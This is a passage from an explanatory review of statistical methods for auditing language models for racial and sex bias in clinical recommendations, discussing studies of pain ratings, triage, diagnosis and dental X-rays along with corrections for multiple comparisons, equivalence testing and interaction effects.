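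With name cues, Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of all seven other groups slightly higher than that of White men, by up to 0.12 points. Most of the difference came from the name Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than those for Todd Walsh, another White man's name. If the audit had used only Greg Baker for White men, the model would have appeared to favor every other group. Young and Matthews did not test whether the two names differed by more than chance, so the result is a reason for caution about relying on a single name, not proof that Gemma responds to this one.

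Having only six cases also limits how low the p-value can go. Young and Matthews used a *sign-flip test*, which treats the direction of each case's average difference as a coin toss, much as the exact McNemar's test treats discordant pairs. The most extreme result is that all six differences have the same sign, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/2⁶, or 0.031. If one case shows no difference, the minimum doubles to 0.0625.

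Young and Matthews compared seven groups with White men. For seven comparisons, the Holm correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. No disparity in six cases could have met that standard, however large it was. An audit would need at least nine cases (2/2⁹ = 0.004), all with disparities in the same direction.

### Fifty clinician-written cases

The second study added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public dataset from 2021 in which a clinician described patients with conditions such as cancer pain, chronic pain and pain after surgery. For each case, the models had to say whether they would offer an opioid and, if so, whether the dose should be low or high. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each pairing one model with one reasoning setting. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but none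 of the strongest models of late 2026. Seventeen of the configurations answered each Q-Pain vignette three times, and the analysis used the average difference in each case.

The extra cases greatly improved precision. On the six cases, the minimum detectable difference in strong-opioid recommendations was 30 percentage points for the noisiest configuration. On the Q-Pain cases, the largest minimum detectable difference was 9 points for offering an opioid and 11 points for recommending the high dose.

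None of the study's 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction for the false discovery rate. Six remained significant after the Holm correction, which Young and Matthews applied separately to each set of seven comparisons. All six came from Q-Pain cases with explicit labels and favored Black patients. In four of them, the model rated a Black patient's pain 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than a White man's. In the other two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids about 10 percentage points more often to Black men and Black women.

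The evidence for a general tendency is modest. Averaged over men and women, Black patients had higher pain ratings than White patients in 15 of 17 configurations with explicit labels and in 12 of 17 with name cues, but the median differences were only 0.03 and 0.02 points. The results aren't independent, because the configurations were tested on the same cases and some share weights. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that training may make models more careful when a prompt states the patient's race.

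Using the same seed for both vignettes greatly reduced differences between paired answers for some models. Ministral-3 14B's pain ratings differed in 50% of pairs with different seeds and 10% of pairs with the same seed. But 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed showed no benefit, including every one with reasoning on or set to high effort. Across the seeded configurations, the median flip rate with the same seed was 0.89 times the rate with different seeds. For the two models that ignored seeds, where there should be no benefit, the ratio was 0.93. The pattern probably arose because the prompt asked for the rating and the decision before the explanation, so models without reasoning chose them within a few tokens, while reasoning models wrote hundreds of tokens first.

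The choice of model affected the recommended dose far more than the patient's identity did. On the Q-Pain cases with explicit labels, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose for White men in 6% of answers, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93%. A higher-precision copy of the same Gemma model, run by a hosting company, recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than the copy on the researchers' own computer, so an audit of one configuration is weak evidence about another.

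### Equivalence testing

*Equivalence testing* can show that a model treats two groups alike to within a stated tolerance, whereas a nonsignificant difference is not enough to show this. The auditor chooses an *equivalence margin*, *M*, a difference small enough to count as none, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true difference is −*M* or lower, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is +*M* or higher. If the auditor can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they can declare the groups equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*M* and +*M*.

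Young and Matthews set the margin for pain severity at one point, half the change that matters clinically to patients with chronic pain. All 574 severity differences in the second study met this margin. Young and Matthews considered it generous, so they also tried tighter ones. Each outcome on the Q-Pain cases had 238 comparisons.

| Outcome | Margin | Comparisons shown to be equivalent | Smallest margin that covers all 238 |
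|---|---|---|---|
| Pain severity | 0.25 points on the scale | 237 | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 | 16.3 percentage points |
| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 | |
| High dose | 10 percentage points | 222 | 15.7 percentage points |
| High dose | 5 percentage points | 118 | |

The severity results don't rule out a meaningful threshold shift. The models rated pain in whole numbers, so an average difference of 0.15 points could mean that 15 patients in 100 get an 8 instead of a 7. That would change their treatment if a hospital gave strong opioids to everyone rated 8 or higher. The treatment decisions are more relevant, but the limits for these are much wider. For the high dose, only half of the comparisons were equivalent within 5 percentage points.

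A difference can be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero, because a significance test checks whether a difference exists and an equivalence test checks whether it is small enough to ignore. DeepSeek gave higher pain ratings for Black men, and the difference remained significant after the Holm correction but was within the quarter-point equivalence margin.

Equivalence takes a large sample. If there is no true difference and every pair comes from a separate case, an audit has 80% power to demonstrate equivalence with about

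n = 8.6π / M²

pairs, where π is the share of discordant pairs. With π at 10%, a margin of 2 percentage points takes about 2,140 pairs, slightly more than the 1,960 needed to detect a 2-point difference. A margin of 1 point takes about 8,560.

Auditors also need to choose the margin before they see the results, since any difference will count as equivalence if the margin is wide enough. Young and Matthews did not preregister either study, and they added the equivalence tests to the first one after a review of their draft. Publishing the smallest margin at which the test would have shown equivalence reduces the problem, because readers can compare it with the margin they would have chosen.

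### Ceiling effects

Some of the equivalence results were nearly inevitable because of a *ceiling effect*. In 9 of the 17 configurations, the model offered White men an opioid in at least 95% of answers, so it could hardly offer one to another group more often. Q-Pain makes this likely because the clinician's own answer is to offer an opioid in all 50 cases.

A ceiling also hides disadvantages. In the oxygen example, the threshold shift that causes a 10-point gap among borderline patients causes only a 1.4-point gap in cases where the reference group gets the decision 97% of the time. An audit of 50 cases would almost certainly miss the smaller gap.

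Llama 3.3 70B offered an opioid to every reference patient and showed no difference for any group. All of its comparisons counted as equivalent, and its minimum detectable difference was zero. The calculation gives zero whenever the answers never vary, so this result doesn't show perfect sensitivity. The high-dose decision was more informative, because 14 of the 17 configurations recommended the high dose to between 10% and 90% of reference patients. This variation gives a disparity room to appear but also makes it harder to measure, which helps explain why fewer of the high-dose comparisons were equivalent.

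### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that advises the public on how urgently to seek care, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days on 30 clinical scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The study also varied four factors: the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's sex, whether the patient reported misleading reassurance or alarm, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance. Each of the 60 versions was run once under each of the 16 combinations of these factors, which gave 960 answers. Three physicians had set the correct urgency on a four-level scale, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

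In the study's cases with one clearly correct level of urgency, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the physicians for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (95% interval about −8 to +14). This excludes a disadvantage for Black patients of more than about 14 points, but not one of 10 points, which would be a serious disparity. Judging by the interval's width, the test had 80% power only for true differences of about 16 points or more. For sex, the main text reports "similar patterns" without an estimate or an interval, so readers cannot tell how large the effect might be.

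The racial estimate also depends on very few cases. The percentages correspond to 19 errors in 112 answers about Black patients and 16 in 112 about White patients. Of these 35 errors, 33 came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health underrated the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, so the error rate in that scenario had little room to rise.

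For ketoacidosis with laboratory results, it underrated 4 of 8 Black patients and 1 of 8 White patients. The three extra errors among Black patients account for the whole racial gap, because the other 30 errors split 15 to 15. If race had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur about 28% of the time. The study therefore provides hardly any evidence about racial disparities in either direction, despite its 960 answers.

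Ramaswamy and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53, although the overall rates imply an odds ratio of only 1.23. Their regression compares patients within the same version of a case. Versions that always get the same answer contribute almost nothing, so the few with mixed answers largely determine the estimate. In a separate test on textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers, so those cases could not have revealed a gap.

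The design could detect some large effects. In borderline cases, misleading comments from family or friends raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, a highly significant increase. But Ramaswamy and colleagues overstate their findings when they describe ChatGPT Health as resistant to the demographic biases of other models. They are more accurate in the abstract, where they note that the intervals include clinically meaningful differences.

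### Clear-cut and ambiguous cases

In 2024, Travis Zack and colleagues published one of the early audits with written cases and found that GPT-4 was less likely to recommend advanced imaging for Black patients. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much the clarity of a case matters. They wrote three clear-cut and three ambiguous descriptions of a patient with anorexia. They paired each description with 192 combinations of sex, race, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence, which gave 1,152 vignettes. Ten configurations of models released between 2023 and 2025 each gave a single diagnosis for every vignette.

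The models diagnosed anorexia in almost 100% of the clear-cut vignettes, whatever the patient's demographics. In the ambiguous vignettes, they diagnosed anorexia 23.6% of the time, and they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. All ten configurations diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients. If McCalla and colleagues had used only the clear-cut vignettes, they would have collected 5,760 answers and found no racial disparity.

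The overall odds ratio of 6.1 for Black patients comes entirely from women, because the effect in men ran the other way. None of the 720 answers about White women gave depression as the diagnosis, so the rate for White men must have been about 50%. A further analysis found that Black men had about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that White men had, which puts their rate at roughly a third. The rate for Black women must then have been around 90%.

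The regression's 95% interval, 5.1 to 7.2, is also too narrow for a claim about ambiguous cases in general, because the regression allowed for differences between the ten configurations but not between the three wordings. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing conclusions on the sample of independent items instead of the small number of models. McCalla and colleagues had at most three such items, and a sign-flip test on three items can't give a p-value below 0.25. The 37-point gap between Black and White patients is very unlikely to be random noise in the answers to these three texts, but it could be much smaller, or reversed, with other ambiguous patients.

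Requiring the models to name one diagnosis and running them at a temperature of 0.1 probably enlarged the gaps. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 can raise the chance of a one-token answer from 55% to 88%. The correct diagnosis is also unclear. In one of the ambiguous wordings, the patient has a flat mood and a poor appetite after a stressful event and denies any preoccupation with food, so depression seems a reasonable answer. The study therefore shows that identity changed the diagnosis, but not which patients got the wrong one.

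## Audits that compare many demographic groups

An auditor can add identities almost as easily as extra runs. McCalla and colleagues gave each patient 192 identities, and several other audits have compared dozens of groups. Each added group increases the chance that at least one disparity will appear by luck. The auditor therefore has to require stronger evidence for every comparison, which makes small disparities harder to detect.

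### Thirty-one labels, four decisions, nine models

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published one of the largest of these audits in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each and collected more than 1.7 million outputs, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half the cases were real and half synthetic. Thirty-one versions of each case labeled the patient by traits such as race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation, and a control version left identity out. The models decided on triage priority, further tests, treatment and mental health assessment.

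The most striking differences concerned mental health. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. This ratio compares a group's recommendations with a clinical standard rather than with another group's recommendations, so it isn't a signed difference. A model that recommended too many assessments for everybody would also have a high ratio. The models also recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. The main patterns remained after a correction for multiple hypothesis testing.

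Correcting for multiple comparisons is essential in this layout. Comparing 31 labels with the control on four decisions in nine models gives 31 × 4 × 9 = 1,116 comparisons. If identity made no difference, about 56 of them (5%) would still be significant at the 5% level, and an auditor could mistake these false positives for real disparities.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a smaller preprint from the project, used the 5% level throughout and described no correction for multiple comparisons. Its 23 labels allowed 828 comparisons, so chance alone would produce about 41 significant results. GPT-4o made mental health recommendations much more often for homeless patients (p < 0.001), and that difference is far too large to be one of these. But Llama 3.1 70B rated Black patients as slightly more urgent (p = 0.035),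 which is the kind of result that 828 comparisons would produce by chance.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

A *family of comparisons* is the set of tests over which an auditor controls false positives jointly. Suppose a family has six tests, with the p-values in the table. Five are below 0.05. Each correction replaces 0.05 with a stricter limit:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
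|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.027 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.400 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here six, and only the smallest p-value passes. The *Holm* correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here two results pass before 0.027 fails against 0.05/4. Both methods keep the chance of any false positive among the six tests at 5% or less. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, so an auditor who only needs a verdict on each test has no reason to use Bonferroni.

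The *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying 0.05 by the p-value's rank and dividing by six. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so do all smaller ones. Here the largest is 0.031, so four results pass, including 0.027, even though it is above its own limit. This method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

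Benjamini–Hochberg suits a screening audit, where a few false leads among many real ones do little harm. It is riskier when the same family of tests includes both strong and weak effects. If 300 of the 1,116 comparisons, mostly about mental health, have tiny p-values, the limit for the next result is 0.05 × 301/1,116, or 0.013, compared with 0.00004 under Bonferroni. A doubtful triage disparity could then be declared significant only because the mental health disparities are so clear.

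Confidence intervals need the same care, though researchers rarely emphasize this, according to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*. About 56 of 1,116 ordinary 95% intervals will miss the true value.

### The cost in cases

A stricter significance threshold requires more matched pairs. With a Bonferroni correction for 1,116 tests, z_a in the sample-size formula rises from 1.96 to 4.08. The number of pairs is roughly proportional to (z_a + z_b)², which rises from 7.85 to 24.2, so the audit needs 3.1 times as many pairs. The table assumes that 10% of pairs are discordant.

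| Tests in the family | Limit for each test | Relative sample size | Pairs to detect a 2-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1,960 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 1.4 | 2,780 |
| 31 | 0.0016 | 2.0 | 3,990 |
| 124 | 0.0004 | 2.4 | 4,790 |
| 1,116 | 0.00004 | 3.1 | 6,050 |

Going from 124 tests to 1,116 increases the required sample by only about a quarter. But an auditor who doesn't enlarge the sample to account for the number of tests loses most of the audit's power. With 1,960 pairs, the chance of detecting a 2-point difference falls from 80% to 10%. Any statistically significant estimate must then be at least 2.9 points, which exaggerates the true difference by at least 45%.

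With 1,000 cases, as in the *Nature Medicine* audit, and the same share of discordant pairs, the minimum detectable difference for one label, one decision and one model is 2.8 points without correction and 4.9 points with a Bonferroni correction across all comparisons. The design could easily detect very large gaps in mental health referrals but would usually miss a 2-point disparity in triage.

### Choosing the family

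The choice of family, the set of comparisons corrected together, can change which differences are significant. In Young and Matthews's pain audit, six differences remained significant after correction within sets of seven comparisons, but none did after correction across all 1,386.

Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), whose group shares several members with Omar's, tested ten models in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*. They gave each model 100 clinic cases with 33 labels and a control, which produced 136,000 answers to four questions. They analyzed the answers using a mixed-effects logistic regression with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The clearest differences were again in mental health referrals, where the odds ratio compared with the control was 1.63 for Black homeless patients and 1.49 for low-income patients.

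For Black transgender men, the odds ratio was 1.44, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 1.77. That interval implies an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0004. A Bonferroni correction would raise it to about 0.014 across the 33 labels on this question, or to about 0.056 across all 132 combinations of label and question. The published p-value, corrected with Benjamini–Hochberg, is 0.006.

The family of comparisons should match the claim being made, although no formula determines which family is right. If an auditor will call a model biased when any of its 124 comparisons is significant, the family is all 124. If a hospital wants to know only whether one model gives Black women less urgent triage levels, the family is that one comparison, as long as the hospital chose the question before anyone saw the results.

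An auditor can therefore preserve a lot of power by naming a few primary contrasts in advance. *Selecting a sample size for studies with repeated measures* gives an example with four primary hypotheses, each tested at 0.0125, which requires 1.4 times the sample of a single test instead of 3.1 times. The auditor can still publish the other comparisons as exploratory and test the most interesting ones on new cases.

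### One reference group for every comparison

When 31 labels are compared with the same control, chance error in the control's measured rate affects every comparison. If that rate is one percentage point too low, all 31 differences are one point too high. When the control and the labels are equally noisy, half the variance of each difference comes from the control, and any two differences have a correlation of 0.5.

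Comparing every label with the same control doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them more likely to occur together. For one question and one model, if the control's estimated rate equals its true rate, only about 0.2 of the 31 labels will be falsely significant on average. If the estimate is two standard errors too low, about 7 will be, all in the same direction. A reader would naturally take seven agreeing results as strong evidence of a pattern, even though they all come from the same error in the control's rate.

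The preprint's pooled analysis of triage shows this pattern. Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients all had urgency scores 0.015 to 0.018 higher than the control on a scale from 0 to 1, each with a p-value of 0.02. These may be separate effects, or they may reflect one slightly low control score or a response to the presence of any label, since the control had none. Comparing the labels with each other would help distinguish these explanations.

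Auditors can reduce the problem by running the reference vignettes more often. With 31 labels, the most efficient split runs the reference about √31 (five to six) times as often as each label. The extra runs reduce noise from random answers but don't remove any effect peculiar to the reference wording. A correction that allows for the correlation also recovers some power, but probably not much. In genetics, where neighboring tests are often strongly correlated, *Accounting for multiple comparisons in a genome-wide association study (GWAS)* found that such a correction gained only a little over Bonferroni.

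### Race and sex in triage

Most of these audits add one label at a time, or a few chosen combinations. A *fully crossed* design uses every combination, so an auditor can see whether two traits together have an effect that neither has alone. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of Chinese models, crossed sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, with two levels each. This gives 32 versions of a case, and the estimate of each trait's effect uses all of them, comparing the 16 at one level with the 16 at the other. With one label at a time, each comparison uses only two versions. However, the audit had only 19 cases, each run 25 times.

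In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) crossed two sexes with six races in the emergency records of 205 patients from the public part of MIMIC. After they removed incomplete records, 2,280 vignettes remained, or 12 for each of 190 patients. Seven models assigned Emergency Severity Index levels at temperature 0. The largest gap was in GPT-4o-mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. Lower levels are more urgent, so the gap favors Native Hawaiian women by two thirds of a level.

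After a Bonferroni correction, race had a significant effect in five models and sex in three. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effects, although the paper states that every model showed significant bias. It also describes White men as the lowest-priority group in all the models, but its averages show this in only three of the seven, with a tie in one of those three.

The results for the four models with the largest gaps seem to be based on far fewer than 190 patients. All 12 of GPT-4o-mini's published averages equal a whole number divided by 65, truncated to three decimals. For GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, the divisors are 44, 60 and 42, while the averages for the other three models fit 190. Lee and colleagues most likely dropped patients for whom a model failed to give a usable answer to at least one version. If so, the results for these four models come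 from an unusual subset of patients.

Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) explain the correction in an earlier version, *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*. They tested 11 combinations of model and prompt and, for simplicity, multiplied each p-value by 10. They ran three tests on each combination, for sex, for race, and for all 12 identities together, and treated each kind of test as a separate family. When GPT-4o-mini reasoned step by step, the corrected p-value for the 12 identities was 0.028. It would have been 0.092 if they had treated all 33 tests as one family.

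### The gap for Black women

A fully crossed design allows an auditor to split the total gap between Black women and White men into three parts:

total gap = race gap among men + sex gap among White patients + remainder

Epidemiologists call the total the *joint disparity* and the remainder, which the separate race and sex gaps don't explain, the *excess intersectional disparity*. In a regression, the remainder is the *interaction* between race and sex. *Intersectional equity in health care* uses the same split for gender and education.

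The averages that Lee and colleagues published give the following values in triage levels, where a minus sign means more urgent:

| Model | Patients (implied) | Total gap | Race gap among men | Sex gap among White patients | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | −0.45 | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 42 | −0.57 | −0.38 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
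| GPT-4o | 44 | −0.02 | −0.11 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 190 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 190 | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.04 | −0.07 |
| o3-mini | 190 | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku have almost the same total gap, but race and gender combine differently in each. In GPT-4o-mini, being Black or being a woman each raises the urgency level, but being both raises it no more than being Black alone. In Claude 3 Haiku, Black women get a more urgent level than the separate race and gender gaps would predict.

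These remainders may be noise. The study's "Sex × Race" test doesn't settle this, because it checks whether any of the 12 identities differs from the others. A race effect that was identical in men and women would be enough to make it significant. This probably happened with Llama 3.1 70B, whose remainder for Black women is 0.02 levels. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes another common mistake, which is to infer an interaction because an effect is significant in one group but not in the other. Showing an interaction requires testing the difference between the two effects.

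Even when the remainder is zero, Black women can have the largest total gap of any group, because the race and gender gaps add up. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that health gaps between such groups in human populations are typically large and mostly additive. The remainder also depends on the scale. If White men get a decision 10% of the time, Black men and White women 20%, and Black women 40%, the remainder is 10 percentage points, but there is no remainder on a ratio scale because each trait doubles the rate.

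### Why interactions take so many cases

If an audit presents every case under four identities, one for each combination of two races and two sexes, it measures the race gap twice, once among men and once among women.

1. Let each of these two gaps have a standard error of *s*, with unrelated chance errors.
2. The main effect of race is their average. Its standard error is s/√2, or 0.71*s*.
3. The interaction is the difference between them. Its standard error is s√2, or 1.41*s*, which is twice as large.
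4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of cases. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect therefore takes four times as many cases.
5. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, the standard error has to be half as large again, which multiplies the number by another four. The total is 16.

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), Gelman also shows that an audit with 80% power to detect a main effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half as large. The main effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, while the interaction is only 0.7 standard errors from zero. At that power, statistically significant estimates of the interaction will on average be more than three times too large.

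When 10% of pairs are discordant, detecting an average race gap of 2 percentage points takes about 980 cases, each shown under all four identities. Detecting a 2-point interaction takes about 3,900 cases, and detecting a 1-point interaction takes about 15,700.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction relative to the average gap. Gelman sets out the alternatives in a 2023 post with nearly the same title. If the race gap is 3 points among men and 5 among women, the average is 4 and the interaction is 2, so the factor is 16. With gaps of 2 and 6 points, the interaction equals the average and the factor is 4. With gaps of 0 and 8 points, the interaction is twice the average, and estimating either one takes the same number of cases.

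The last pattern appeared in Schulman's experiment, where physicians referred Black men as often as White men but Black women 12 points less often. An auditor who suspects that only one intersection is affected can therefore detect the interaction with a sample of ordinary size. The average race effect is then of little interest, and comparing Black women directly with White women is the better primary contrast.

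### Pulling estimates toward the average

With dozens of intersections, some auditors may prefer a multilevel model to a long list of corrected tests. This model assumes that the true gaps of all the groups come from a common distribution and uses the other groups to improve each estimate. In its simplest form,

adjusted gap = average gap + V/(V + SE²) × (measured gap − average gap)

where *V* is the variance of the true gaps between groups and SE is the standard error of one measured gap. If the true gaps vary a lot compared with the noise, the adjusted gap stays close to the measured one. If they hardly vary, the model attributes most of the differences to chance and pulls every group toward the average.

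*A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on simulated blood-sugar data for 33,000 people in 384 groups defined by sex, race, education, income and age. The measured group averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8 before adjustment and from 34.2 to 48.1 after it. Some groups had fewer than ten people, and a few unusual members can greatly shift the average of a group that small. For this reason, *Intersectionality and benefit receipt* recommends the method to reduce false positives in small groups.

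The same property can hide a real outlier. Suppose 30 of 31 labels have no gap, one has a true gap of 3 percentage points, and every measured gap has a standard error of 1 point. The variance of the true gaps is about 0.28, so the statistical model keeps about 22% of each group's measured distance from the average. The 3-point gap is typically estimated at about 0.7 points, which looks unremarkable. If the true gap were 6 points instead, the estimate would typically be about 3.3 points. The statistical model performs badly here because it assumes that gaps vary gradually from group to group, which is false when the audited system mistreats a single group.

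The small-group argument is also weaker for audits of language models than for surveys, because the auditor can show every identity on the same number of cases. All groups then have similar standard errors, and the adjustment shrinks their gaps by the same proportion without changing their order. It still gives more realistic estimates of the largest gaps in a long list. An auditor who uses it should also publish the unadjusted gaps and separately test any group that was a concern beforehand.

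### Tiny gaps in dental X-rays

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) report a large audit with careful corrections. They gave 705 panoramic dental X-rays to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. Each X-ray came with the same description of a 42-year-old with tooth pain and was tested under ten combinations of race and sex and under two controls, which produced 25,380 outputs in total. Among other things, the models rated the prognosis and how invasive the treatment should be, each from 1 to 5.

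Saravi and colleagues named three hypotheses and five primary outcomes in advance and tested each outcome at 0.01 within each model. They treated everything else as secondary or exploratory. The main significant shifts on the two five-point scales were:

| Model | Outcome | Comparison | Shift in categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prognosis | Black vs. White | 0.055 worse |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prognosis | Women vs. men | 0.043 better |
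| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prognosis | Asian vs. White | 0.029 better |
| GPT-5.4 | Treatment | Hispanic vs. White | 0.052 more invasive |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Treatment | Black vs. White | 0.026 more invasive |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Treatment | Women vs. men | 0.015 less invasive |

Saravi and colleagues point out that a clinician would never notice shifts this small in an individual recommendation. But as with the pain ratings, the models answered in whole numbers, so an average shift of 0.055 means that a net 5 or 6 patients in 100 received a prognosis one category worse. Whether this matters depends on what a dentist would do differently for those patients. The audit also had no expert ratings to compare the answers with.

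The choice of family mattered less here than in the other audits. Counting all 75 race and sex contrasts on the primary outcomes would lower the limit from 0.01 to about 0.0007. Claude's prognosis shift for Black patients is almost eight standard errors from zero and would pass easily. GPT-5.4's shift for Hispanic patients is four standard errors from zero and would also pass if the standard errors are accurate. They could be up to 30% too small, because the regression let X-rays differ in their overall ratings but not in the effect of race. In that worst case, the GPT-5.4 result would pass the limit of 0.01 but not the stricter one.

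Saravi and colleagues found no significant interaction between race and sex, but their data are too imprecise to support their conclusion that race had similar effects in men and women. For Claude's prognosis ratings, the standard error of an interaction would be about 0.014, so the audit would usually fail to detect an interaction smaller than about 0.05 categories, which is nearly the size of the largest race effect.

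The comparisons with White patients also share a reference group, so Claude's slightly higher confidence for all four other groups (by 0.30 to 0.39 points out of 100) could be a single response to the label "White" instead of four separate effects. The two controls weren't interchangeable either. GPT-5.4's confidence differed on 369 of the 705 X-rays (52%) between prompts that listed race and sex as "Not stated" and prompts that left the fields out. Filling in an identity changed its confidence less often, 46% of the time.

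Because precision improves with sample size, almost any difference will be statistically significant in a large enough audit. With 10% of pairs discordant, about 785,000 pairs would give 80% power to detect a gap of 0.1 percentage points, or one patient in a thousand. Counting outputs instead of cases also makes an audit look larger than it is. Pooling the nine models in the *Nature Medicine* design gives 9,000 pairs for each label and decision, but these come from only 1,000 cases.

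An equivalence margin is more useful for judging gaps like those in the dental audit. If Saravi and colleagues had decided beforehand to ignore shifts of less than a tenth of a category, every race difference they reported in treatment and prognosis would have counted as equivalent, including the statistically significant ones. The models differed from each other much more. Without any demographic information, Claude diagnosed deep decay in 82% of the X-rays, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 diagnosed impacted teeth in about 85% of the same images.

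## Audits built from hospital records

Written cases show how a model treats the patients their writers chose to describe. Cases drawn from hospital records can support broader conclusions, because the records also show how common each kind of patient is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers define which people, tasks and settings a finding should apply to. Hospital records help define the people, but they help much less with the tasks and settings.

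### 9,346 pairs from one hospital

Young and Matthews began their triage audit with the 407,428 adult visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that remained after they removed 4,577 obstetric visits and 6,155 patients who left before anyone saw them. The results therefore cover neither group. They sorted the visits by the nurse's triage level and by eight kinds of complaint, then drew visits at random from each combination, aiming for equal numbers. As a result, rare cases are overrepresented in the sample. Level 1 patients, for example, make up 16.8% of the sample but 5.9% of visits.

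Five models from five companies assigned a triage level to both vignettes of every pair, at temperature 0. A plain prompt asked for a level and a brief reason. Other versions told the model to reason step by step or to ignore demographics.

The audit reports a ratio, *r*, of flips that gave the woman the less urgent level to flips that gave it to the man. If the less urgent level counts as the decision, the signed difference follows from the ratio and the flip rate:

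signed difference = flip rate × (r − 1)/(r + 1)

For DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference is 12.0% × 1.15/3.15, or 4.4 percentage points against women. For Nemotron-3-Super, it is 43.8% × (−0.08)/1.92, or 1.8 points against men. The table gives the differences in points, with a minus sign where men did worse.

| Model | Flip rate, plain prompt | Ratio, plain prompt | Signed difference, plain prompt | Signed difference, step by step | Signed difference, told to ignore demographics |
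|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −4.2 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 | −3.4 | −1.0 |

At a flip rate of 12%, 9,346 pairs are enough to detect a difference of about 1 point, so the differences for GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 under the plain prompt could easily be due to chance.

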